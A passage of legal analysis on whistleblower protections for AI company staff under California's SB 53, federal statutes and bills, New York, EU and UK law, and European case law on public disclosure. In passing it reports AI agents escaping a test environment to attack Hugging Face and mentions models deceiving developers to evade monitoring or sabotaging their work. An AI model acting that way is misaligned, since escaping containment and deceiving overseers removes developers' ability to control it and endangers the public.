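SB 53 makes it easier to prove retaliation. The employee must show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. The same rule applies to lawsuits under section 1102.5.

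This could change the outcome in a case like that of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. If one of them had previously sent the attorney general a protected report, a court might have accepted the timing as evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to produce its evidence about mishandled information and show that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Staff who discuss a worry only with colleagues at other organisations do not get this help.

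A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to stop a dismissal from taking effect. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force if the company appeals. It does not prevent the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated, so disputes over whether the company's stated reason is a pretext would continue.

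The fines for retaliation are much weaker. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per employee for each act of retaliation, but a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each misleading statement and each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* also contrasts the fine with pay at these companies, which is often in the mid to high six figures. The main financial threat to the company is the employee's own lawsuit, in which a court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

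The amount an employee could recover is less certain. LawAI expects successful claimants to receive damages, but Luskin notes that section 1107.1 does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts litigation over them. Luskin adds that the law permits arbitration agreements, so an employee who has signed one may have to argue the case in private. The law does not mention unvested shares, which are often the largest sum at stake. It also does not protect family members, which LawAI considers a strong deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

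### What happens after a report

Covered employees can use the whistleblower hotline that the attorney general already runs for all industries. Hotline staff refer calls to the appropriate government authority, which decides whether to investigate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. LawAI's claim that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too strong for the hotline.

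SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not list the risk of revealing the employee's identity. An employee who wants to remain anonymous should therefore assume that officials outside the attorney general's office may read the report.

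SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to reply to a report, although it requires large companies to give monthly updates to employees who report internally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative points to the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which sets limits of seven days and three months. Without a deadline, an employee cannot easily tell whether an unanswered report has failed or whether officials are still working on it. A reviewer judging how long the employee should have waited can consider only how urgent the danger was.

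The attorney general's power to act is also limited. LawAI wrote in January 2026 that the office had no clear mandate to intervene where a company had broken no law. In the nerve agent example, the researcher may safely report the danger, but if the release complies with the framework, SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to stop it.

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large frontier developers also send the office regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. LawAI finds that the office has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing.

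Almost every kind of critical safety incident involves harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Companies do not have to report a danger that has not yet caused an incident, so Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law leaves individual employees with the burden of warning about catastrophic risks from released models.

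SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who warns the Office of Emergency Services, rather than the attorney general, about a danger that breaks no law. But the office is a government agency, so an employee who thinks the company has missed the 15-day deadline can report that violation to it under section 1102.5. Contractors can report incidents to the office as members of the public, but it does not have to review those reports, and sending one does not protect them from losing a contract.

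### The attorney general's record

The first test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

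OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not found long-range autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

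The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, this time about the Astra models. The group said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

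This record is weak evidence of how the office would treat an employee's complaint. The Midas Project had only public documents and could not know what OpenAI's staff had understood the framework to mean before the release. An employee with an email from a manager acknowledging that the safeguards were required would give the office much better evidence. The office does not comment on investigations, so its silence does not prove that it has ignored a complaint.

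The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted more openly on the attack on Hugging Face. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

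The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definitions help explain the gap, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and a cyberattack only if the harm passes the catastrophic threshold.

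The lawsuit suggests that the attorney general may be able to act against conduct that SB 53 allows. Nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the public even if no AI statute forbids it. If the court accepts that argument, a covered employee's report of a lawful danger could become evidence in a similar case. But the state sued after an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. It has not yet shown that it would sue based on an insider's warning about a danger that has harmed nobody.

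The two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring could have tried this route if they were covered employees with reasonable grounds to fear an autonomous attack causing over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The actual attack did not come close to that, as far as is known, but a reasonable fear beforehand might have been enough. They could also have reported a violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that such tests were under strict control and constant oversight. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that such a statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk could report it under section 1102.5 without being a covered employee.

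The number of people who have used the new protections is still unknown. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. It will cover only reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because employees who doubt the government's response might not report even serious dangers. Ganz and Koch cite an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The survey is weak evidence about staff in general, since Koch founded the initiative and their article does not give the number of respondents. Ganz and Koch also note that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert, which could improve its answers to technical reports.

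### The arguments for and against the law

SB 53 can protect AI company staff in California who report dangerous but legal conduct. Section 1102.5 would not have covered, for example, a researcher's warning about a lawful release. Supporters say SB 53 is the first law to protect such reports by AI staff. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect similar warnings, as does California's law on patient care. Wiener therefore overstated the law's novelty when he told the newspaper that it was the first he knew of in any field to cover a safety practice that may not violate the law.

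Business groups opposed this part of the bill for the opposite reason. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association argued that existing law was already robust and that tying it to illegal acts set a clear standard. They said that people in research may reasonably disagree about what counts as a risk, and that a "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective test. That test is harder to apply than a list of illegal acts, but the standard they favoured would leave out most of what worries AI safety staff, since few laws forbid releasing a dangerous model.

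Most other critics think the law protects too few people. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have protected contractors and advisers as well as employees, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The working group he then set up also recommended broad protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that in March 2025 the new bill covered all employees of the developers it applied to, and by July it also covered contractors.

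Amendments in late August and early September removed contractors, limited the protection for reporting dangers to covered employees, and cut the maximum penalty for the company's other violations from $10 million to $1 million. Not every change favoured the companies. The March version required more than 100 casualties, and the final law requires more than 50. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Wiener's spokesman attributed the amendments to talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

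Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower version of the law. Companies feared for their trade secrets, and he thought protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely. These concerns explain why a legislature might limit which staff can take confidential material outside the company, but they are a poor reason to exclude contractors who test models for safety. Those contractors have already seen the secrets, and the attorney general has to consider trade secrets before sharing a report.

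Section 1107.1 of SB 53 covers dangers that have not yet caused harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, apart from predicted catastrophes and violations of law. Its comparison table omits those exceptions and wrongly lists warnings before harm as unprotected. The confusion probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm. That definition helps to determine who is a covered employee, but it does not limit what a covered employee may report.

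After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said it wanted an amendment "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Restoring contractors and outside evaluators to the whistleblower provisions would close the widest gap. Until then, a reviewer cannot fairly expect a contractor to have used California's authorities as an employee would. The office will accept a contractor's report, but the contractor's company can end the contract the next day without breaking either statute.

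## Reporting to federal authorities and regulators outside California

No federal law specifically protects AI staff. An employee who warns a federal agency is protected only if the concern falls under a statute written for another field. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. They add that private-sector statutes generally protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, which rarely include an unsafe model. The most useful of these statutes concern securities, federal contracts and workplace safety.

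### Securities law and what changes when a company goes public

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of publicly traded companies from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers staff of private companies, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that its protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC.

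Neither statute protects a warning about danger alone. A researcher's finding that a model gives usable help with a nerve agent is not in itself a securities matter, but it becomes one if the company has told investors that the model's safeguards passed tests they had failed, and if a reasonable investor would care that they failed.

Before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, an employee who thought the company had misled its private investors could go to the SEC under Dodd-Frank, but neither Dodd-Frank nor Sarbanes-Oxley protected an email to a manager on the same subject. Sarbanes-Oxley now protects that email. As a listed company, Anthropic must also make many more statements that could be wrong. It has to publish annual and quarterly reports, and it must generally disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.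 The same rules have applied to Alphabet and Meta for years.

SEC rules also forbid anyone from obstructing a person who wants to contact the agency about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC applied this rule to the exit agreements of a private energy company, Monolith Resources. The rule therefore also helps staff at AI companies that have not sold shares to the public, and whistleblowers relied on the same principle in their July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. The rule does not cover conversations with journalists.

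### Federal contracts and workplace safety

Employees of federal contractors have a broader protection that is often overlooked in discussions of AI. One statute covers defence contractors and another covers most civilian ones. Both protect employees who report gross mismanagement, violations of law related to a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger is not illegal. The people who can receive these reports include members of Congress, an agency's inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, and managers with authority to investigate.

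Google has a classified contract with the Pentagon, so its staff may be able to use the defence statute. The statute does not expressly require the danger to come from the contract, but a company would probably argue that a chatbot's flaws are unrelated to its defence work. The statutes also exclude some reports about intelligence agencies, and nobody may send classified information to anyone without clearance. An employee would need legal advice before relying on this route.

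Congress has been considering changes to these rules. In 2026 the House took up the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (Congressional Record, 2026), which aims to protect contractors from reprisals ordered by federal employees. The Senate passed its own version, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (Bill Sponsor, 2025), on 29 April. The change could matter if an official pressed an AI company to remove a critic.

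Workplace safety law offers much less protection. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects a technician who complains about dangerous wiring in a data centre, but not a researcher who complains about a danger to the public. The technician has only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint and cannot sue under the act; only the Labor Department can.

If a covered employee in California fears a catastrophe from conduct that breaks no law, SB 53 may protect their report to a "federal authority" more strongly than any federal law does.

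### What each federal recipient can do

The SEC can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and sue. It may pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a case brings penalties above $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it received roughly 24,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 individuals. Awards often come years after the tip, so these figures can't be used to calculate a success rate. The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors about a model, but it has no authority to keep a dangerous model off the market.

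The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and more than twenty other statutes, and it can order a company to reinstate an employee. It doesn't investigate whether a model is safe.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models in cooperation with the companies and is the federal body most likely to understand a technical report. CAISI could check whether an employee has misread a result, but it has no general power to stop a release, and no federal whistleblower statute names it. It would probably count as a federal authority under California's SB 53, though no court has decided this.

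Staff can tell members of Congress about any danger, whether or not it breaks the law. A committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and an individual member can write to a company, as Casar did to OpenAI, and publicise its answers. Sarbanes-Oxley and the contractor statutes list members of Congress as recipients of protected disclosures, but LawAI doubts that SB 53 does.

Reporting a danger that breaks no law to federal authorities can lead to a technical check, an inquiry or political pressure, but not to an order to stop. Reporting can still be useful, because a company may delay a release to avoid a hearing, and a competent official may persuade the employee that the danger is smaller than it looks.

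### How retaliation complaints have fared

An employee who loses a job after making a report protected by Sarbanes-Oxley has 180 days to complain to OSHA. The rules of proof are much the same as under SB 53. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee may sue in federal court. Sarbanes-Oxley prevents the company from forcing the case into private arbitration.

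These rules favour employees on paper, but employees rarely win. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that 3.6% of employees won at the first stage and 6.5% won on appeal within the department. A 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered all the statutes OSHA enforced and found somewhat better results. In the 2007 financial year, about a fifth of completed cases ended in the employee's favour, nearly always through a settlement.

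Both figures are old, and none of the complaints came from an AI company. They also combine strong claims with weak ones, and companies tend to settle the strong ones before anyone rules on them. A low rate of formal wins therefore doesn't show that 96% of complaints were unfounded, or that the department wrongly rejected most of them. If reporting leads to a dispute, an employee can reasonably expect to get either a settlement or nothing.

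Federal whistleblower cases can take more than a decade. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, lost his job in 2012 after complaining that colleagues had pressed him to skew his research. The Labor Department did not decide his retaliation complaint within 180 days, so he sued, and in 2017 a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court overturned the award. In 2024 the Supreme Court revived the case, ruling that whistleblowers need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. In 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court threw out the award again because of an instruction to the jury and ordered a new trial.

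This record can help someone reviewing an AI company employee's conduct judge how dangerous it was for the employee to use the channel. An employee can reasonably say that the promise of legal protection did little to reassure them. But the figures only cover what happens to employees, and an agency may act on a warning even if the employee who gave it later loses a claim for compensation.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

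Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job and whichever company pays them. In the nerve agent example from the discussion of California law, both the contractor who tested the filter, whom neither California statute protects, and the researcher who expected 40 casualties could report the danger with protection.

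The bill protects reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal technology at or near the state of the art, and failures "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors about poor cybersecurity would probably fall into the second category, and he would not have needed to show that anyone could be hurt.

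Supporters consider this last category the most important part of the bill. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, they argue, an employee who had foreseen the escape and told an official might have no protection today but would under the bill. Twenty-two groups made a similar argument to the committee responsible for the bill, writing that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

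The bill's wording is narrower than these summaries suggest, because it covers a failure to respond to a danger rather than the danger itself. A tester who sends a manager the first alarming result has not yet accused anyone of failing to respond, so a company could argue that the bill doesn't cover the message. A court might well reject that argument, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief. Still, a careful employee would describe both the danger and what the company had done about it. In practice, the wording favors people who raise a concern with the company before going to the government.

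The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision after 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not insist on arbitration first. The complaint would not be anonymous, because the department would have to notify the employer and everyone named in it.

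The bill allows up to six years to file a court case, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department. The aviation whistleblower law whose procedure the bill borrows allows 90 days for that complaint, so someone who spent a year negotiating with the company might be unable to sue.

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest proposal but argue that neither it nor its rivals address every pressure that keeps AI insiders quiet. One obvious pressure is the risk of losing unvested shares. The bill lists back pay but not equity, so an employee would have to persuade the Labor Department or a court to restore the shares as an "other appropriate remedy". Ganz and Koch complained that SB 53 leaves outside evaluators exposed. S. 1792 would do the same in most cases, because it restrains only a company that pays the person for their work. A researcher paid by METR, for example,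 could not use it against Anthropic.

The bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting, but sharing company documents may not be lawful. An employee may need to include a test report to make a warning credible. The exception in federal trade secret law does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law, and the bill would leave that exception unchanged. A company could therefore accept that the employee was free to warn a senator and still sue over the test report.

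### The defence bill amendment and the House draft

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. This gives the amendment a better chance of a vote than a separate bill has. S. 1792 already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues count their inclusion in the amendment as an improvement on that bill.

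In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section covers the same people as S. 1792, bans forced arbitration in the same way and offers the same remedies. But it is weaker on the most important point, because it defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law and drops both the danger standard and the separate protection for reporting security lapses.

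The section may also bring back the danger standard, because it protects disclosures "under" two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If courts read this as extending that protection to private-sector employees, the House draft comes close to S. 1792, though it does not cover dangers to national security. If they read it as referring only to federal employees, it adds almost nothing for AI company staff. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* supports the narrow reading, because it describes the section as protecting reports of "a violation of federal AI law". Relying on the broad reading would be a considerable risk.

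The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Laws of general application would survive, so section 1102.5 would still protect Californians, including when they report breaches of the new federal duties instead of SB 53's. It is less clear whether California could still enforce section 1107.1, which protects reports of dangers that break no law. That section regulates how companies treat employees, not how they build models, but it applies only to AI developers. If it were blocked and the courts also read the House draft narrowly, safety researchers in California would have less protection than they have now.

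In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented as part of the same framework. None of the bill's nine sections deals with whistleblowers. It would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois as targets. Whistleblower protection is not on the list of subjects that states could no longer regulate, so section 1107.1 would probably survive this version.

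The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the federal government lacks. Under the bill, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and would not need a technical assessment first. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation.

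Of the two bills, S. 1792 would make it safer for staff to warn officials, but most of those officials cannot stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would create an official with the power to stop one, but would give staff no new protection for reporting to that official. Covered employees in California could rely on SB 53 when making such a report, but those in most other states could not.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

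None of these proposals has become law, as far as is publicly known. In June 2026, thirteen months after Grassley's announcement, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed S. 1792 and its House companion as only introduced.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Industry groups were still lobbying for additions on 2 November, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, has since described the bill as "almost done". But amendment 6115 will become law only if the final text includes it, and there is no public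 confirmation that it will.

The House draft is the least likely to pass. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect it to get through committee or the House. Its sponsors then put their frontier AI rules into a bill without the whistleblower section. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred that bill to two committees on 23 July, and lists no later action by September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that month that none of the eleven AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor.

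Republican senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them. Kennedy was promoting his own short bill as the exception, so he had a reason to be pessimistic about the others. But the calendar supports his view, because any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

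### New York

New York already protects people who report dangerous activity, even if it is legal. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers current and former employees, and individual contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They may report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress and federal, state and local agencies. The law sets no minimum number of deaths and applies in every industry.

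A safety researcher at an AI company who tells a member of Congress about a dangerous but legal model has clearer protection if they work in New York than if they work in San Francisco. The protection depends on where the researcher works, so someone working in California cannot gain it by reporting to New York authorities.

Section 740 also contains a last-resort condition of its own. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The law waives this step if the employee reasonably believes any of the following:

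- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- Telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
- The activity could endanger the welfare of a child.
- Telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to the employee or someone else.
- The supervisor already knows about the activity and will not correct it.

These exceptions resemble the moral standard for futile or dangerous channels, and show that a legislature can write that standard into law without requiring exhaustion. But they excuse an employee only from telling the company. Section 740 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper instead of a public body.

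### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. In November 2025 it opened an online whistleblower tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials reply through a secure inbox.

The EU's AI Office has more power over frontier models than any American body except perhaps a court. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so the office's powers can cover Claude models below California's threshold. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of models that pose systemic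 risk, so leaving a danger unaddressed may violate European law even if it is lawful in the United States.

American employees can use the tool, and Ganz and Koch predicted that some would if no American authority had comparable expertise. But an American employee would have much less legal protection than a colleague in Dublin. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has covered reports of AI Act violations, through the national laws of member states. An Irish court can apply Ireland's law to a dismissal there, but that law is unlikely to help someone whom a Californian company dismisses in California.

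American law does not protect employees who report to foreign regulators, because SB 53 does not list those regulators as recipients and section 1102.5 concerns violations of American law. The trade secret exception covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so an employee who sends confidential documents to EU regulators may lose a defence that would have applied to a report to California officials. Federal law also punishes the theft of trade secrets more severely if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. A safety warning to a regulator is far from espionage, but a prosecutor or employer might not draw that distinction, so it is worth taking legal advice before sending one.

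OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risk is a sign of a healthy company culture. If a signatory dismissed an American employee for contacting the EU's AI Office, the office could hold that against the company, but the employee could not sue under the code.

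For most American staff, reporting to the AI Office is safe only if they stay anonymous. It works best when the concern involves a model already on sale in Europe and the employee can describe the problem without attaching documents. An employee in California who wants to report a catastrophic danger is normally better off going to the attorney general, who has weaker powers but whose office is named in the law as a protected recipient.

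### The United Kingdom

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, among other things, a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger can come from legal activity and can arise abroad. A Google DeepMind researcher in London could therefore report a hazardous model to the company without identifying a broken law or predicting 50 casualties.

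Finding an outside recipient is difficult because the law protects reports to a list of regulators on the subjects each one handles, and Britain has no general AI regulator. The UK AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate the companies that make them. A researcher might report to the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with risks to the public from people's work, or to a member of Parliament, since MPs are on the list for matters within the regulators' remits. Either would require a legal argument that nobody appears to have tested in a case involving an AI model.

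Under British law, a dismissed whistleblower can bring a claim from the first day of employment, and compensation has no upper limit. But the employment tribunal must find that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than the American test of a contributing factor. The protection generally depends on working in Britain, so it gives an employee in California little reason to contact a British regulator.

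### Whether a bill is a reason to wait

The last-resort condition covers only channels that exist. Nobody can report under S. 1792 today, so a reviewer should not count it among the channels an employee failed to try. The case is harder when an employee could either report now without protection or wait and report later with it.

Waiting makes sense only if the law is likely to arrive before the harm. If an employee believes that a company's testing has been too lax for a year, and no release is due soon, waiting a few weeks to see whether the defence bill contains amendment 6115 would add little risk and might save the employee's career. If the company plans to release the model in ten days, waiting would expose the public to the danger for a chance of personal protection. If the defence bill is settled without the amendment, the wait could last indefinitely, because a new Congress would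 have to begin again.

If S. 1792 passes, it would not necessarily protect people who reported before it took effect. The bill does not address earlier reports, and courts normally apply new statutes only to later conduct. Because the conduct it forbids is retaliation, it might protect someone who reports today and is dismissed after the law takes effect, but it would be unlikely to help someone dismissed before then.

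The bill would protect employees from punishment for reporting, but members of Congress and CAISI can already receive their warnings. The lack of protection is a real reason for a frightened employee to stay silent, but a poor reason to choose a newspaper over a congressional committee. Going to a newspaper offers no more protection and will probably spread the information further. An employee willing to risk dismissal by leaking a document can take the same risk by speaking to the committee first.

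## When a weak or captured channel need not be tried

An employee who gives a confidential document to a newspaper needs a good reason for not trying a congressional committee first. Courts and legislators have considered such reasons for decades, in cases about nurses, tax clerks, prisoners and protesters. Their tests differ mainly in how unlikely a channel must be to work before a person may skip it.

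### European tests

The EU's whistleblowing directive has the most detailed list. Under Article 15, *Public Disclosures*, a person who publicises a breach of EU law keeps their legal protection if they first reported it to an authority and "no appropriate action was taken" in time. They need not have told their employer. They can also go public without reporting to anyone if they have reasonable grounds to believe any of the following:

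- The breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", as in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible.
- Reporting to an authority would put them at risk of retaliation.
- Reporting to an authority would have a "low prospect" of getting the breach dealt with, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

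Authorities normally have about three months to follow up, but according to a European Parliament summary, they can take six in justified cases. Someone who relies on an authority's inaction may have to wait the full six months.

The exceptions for retaliation and poor prospects concern reports to an authority, not to the employer. An engineer in Dublin who fears punishment from a manager may skip the manager and go to a regulator, but that fear alone does not protect them if they call a journalist. Under the directive's preamble, objective criteria decide whether an authority's response was appropriate, so the reporter's disappointment is not enough. Article 15 carries over well to AI staff because it was written for ordinary workplaces, including private companies. Its main limit is that it covers breaches of EU law but not dangers that are lawful.

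In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights derived a more flexible test from the right to free expression. Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, was fired for giving a newspaper letters suggesting that the deputy speaker of parliament had pressured prosecutors. The court held that an employee should first report to a superior or another competent body, and should go to the public only "as a last resort", when reporting that way is "clearly impracticable".

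Guja met this test. His office had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing, and the Prosecutor General had known about the letters for about six months without any sign of responding. The government argued that Guja could have gone to parliament or the ombudsman, but the judges said it had given no satisfactory evidence that either would have worked. On this approach, once an employee has given plausible reasons for thinking a channel would not work, the other side has to show that it would have.

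The same court applied the rule to a company in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011). Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse in a Berlin home for the elderly, complained to her superiors many times between January 2003 and October 2004 that she was overburdened. Official inspectors had also criticised the home and blamed staff shortages. In December 2004 she filed a criminal complaint, and her employer, a state-owned company, dismissed her. The German government said she should have waited for the report of an inspection held that November.

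The judges disagreed. In her experience, earlier inspections had changed nothing, and a 2006 check found that the same faults persisted. The judges also counted it in her favour that she went to prosecutors before handing out leaflets. By this reasoning, an AI company employee who has watched managers ignore several outside evaluations need not wait for another one before going to a regulator.

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) went furthest in excusing employees from reporting internally first. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of multinational companies. The tax arrangements were legal, so his superiors had no wrongdoing to correct and could not be expected to end the firm's normal business at his request. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that in such a case an employee may report directly to outsiders, including the media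 where necessary. It also listed other situations that can excuse an employee from reporting internally, including an unreliable internal channel and likely retaliation.

Building and selling AI models is also a legal business, but *Halet* does not excuse all AI staff from using internal channels. It helps a researcher who thinks that building ever more capable models is reckless, because no manager is going to close the company, but not one who has found a fault in a safety filter, because repairing filters is part of the company's normal work. The judges also weighed the public interest against every harm the disclosure could cause. Publishing the tax returns breached professional secrecy, but it could not have helped anyone make a weapon, as some disclosures about AI models might.

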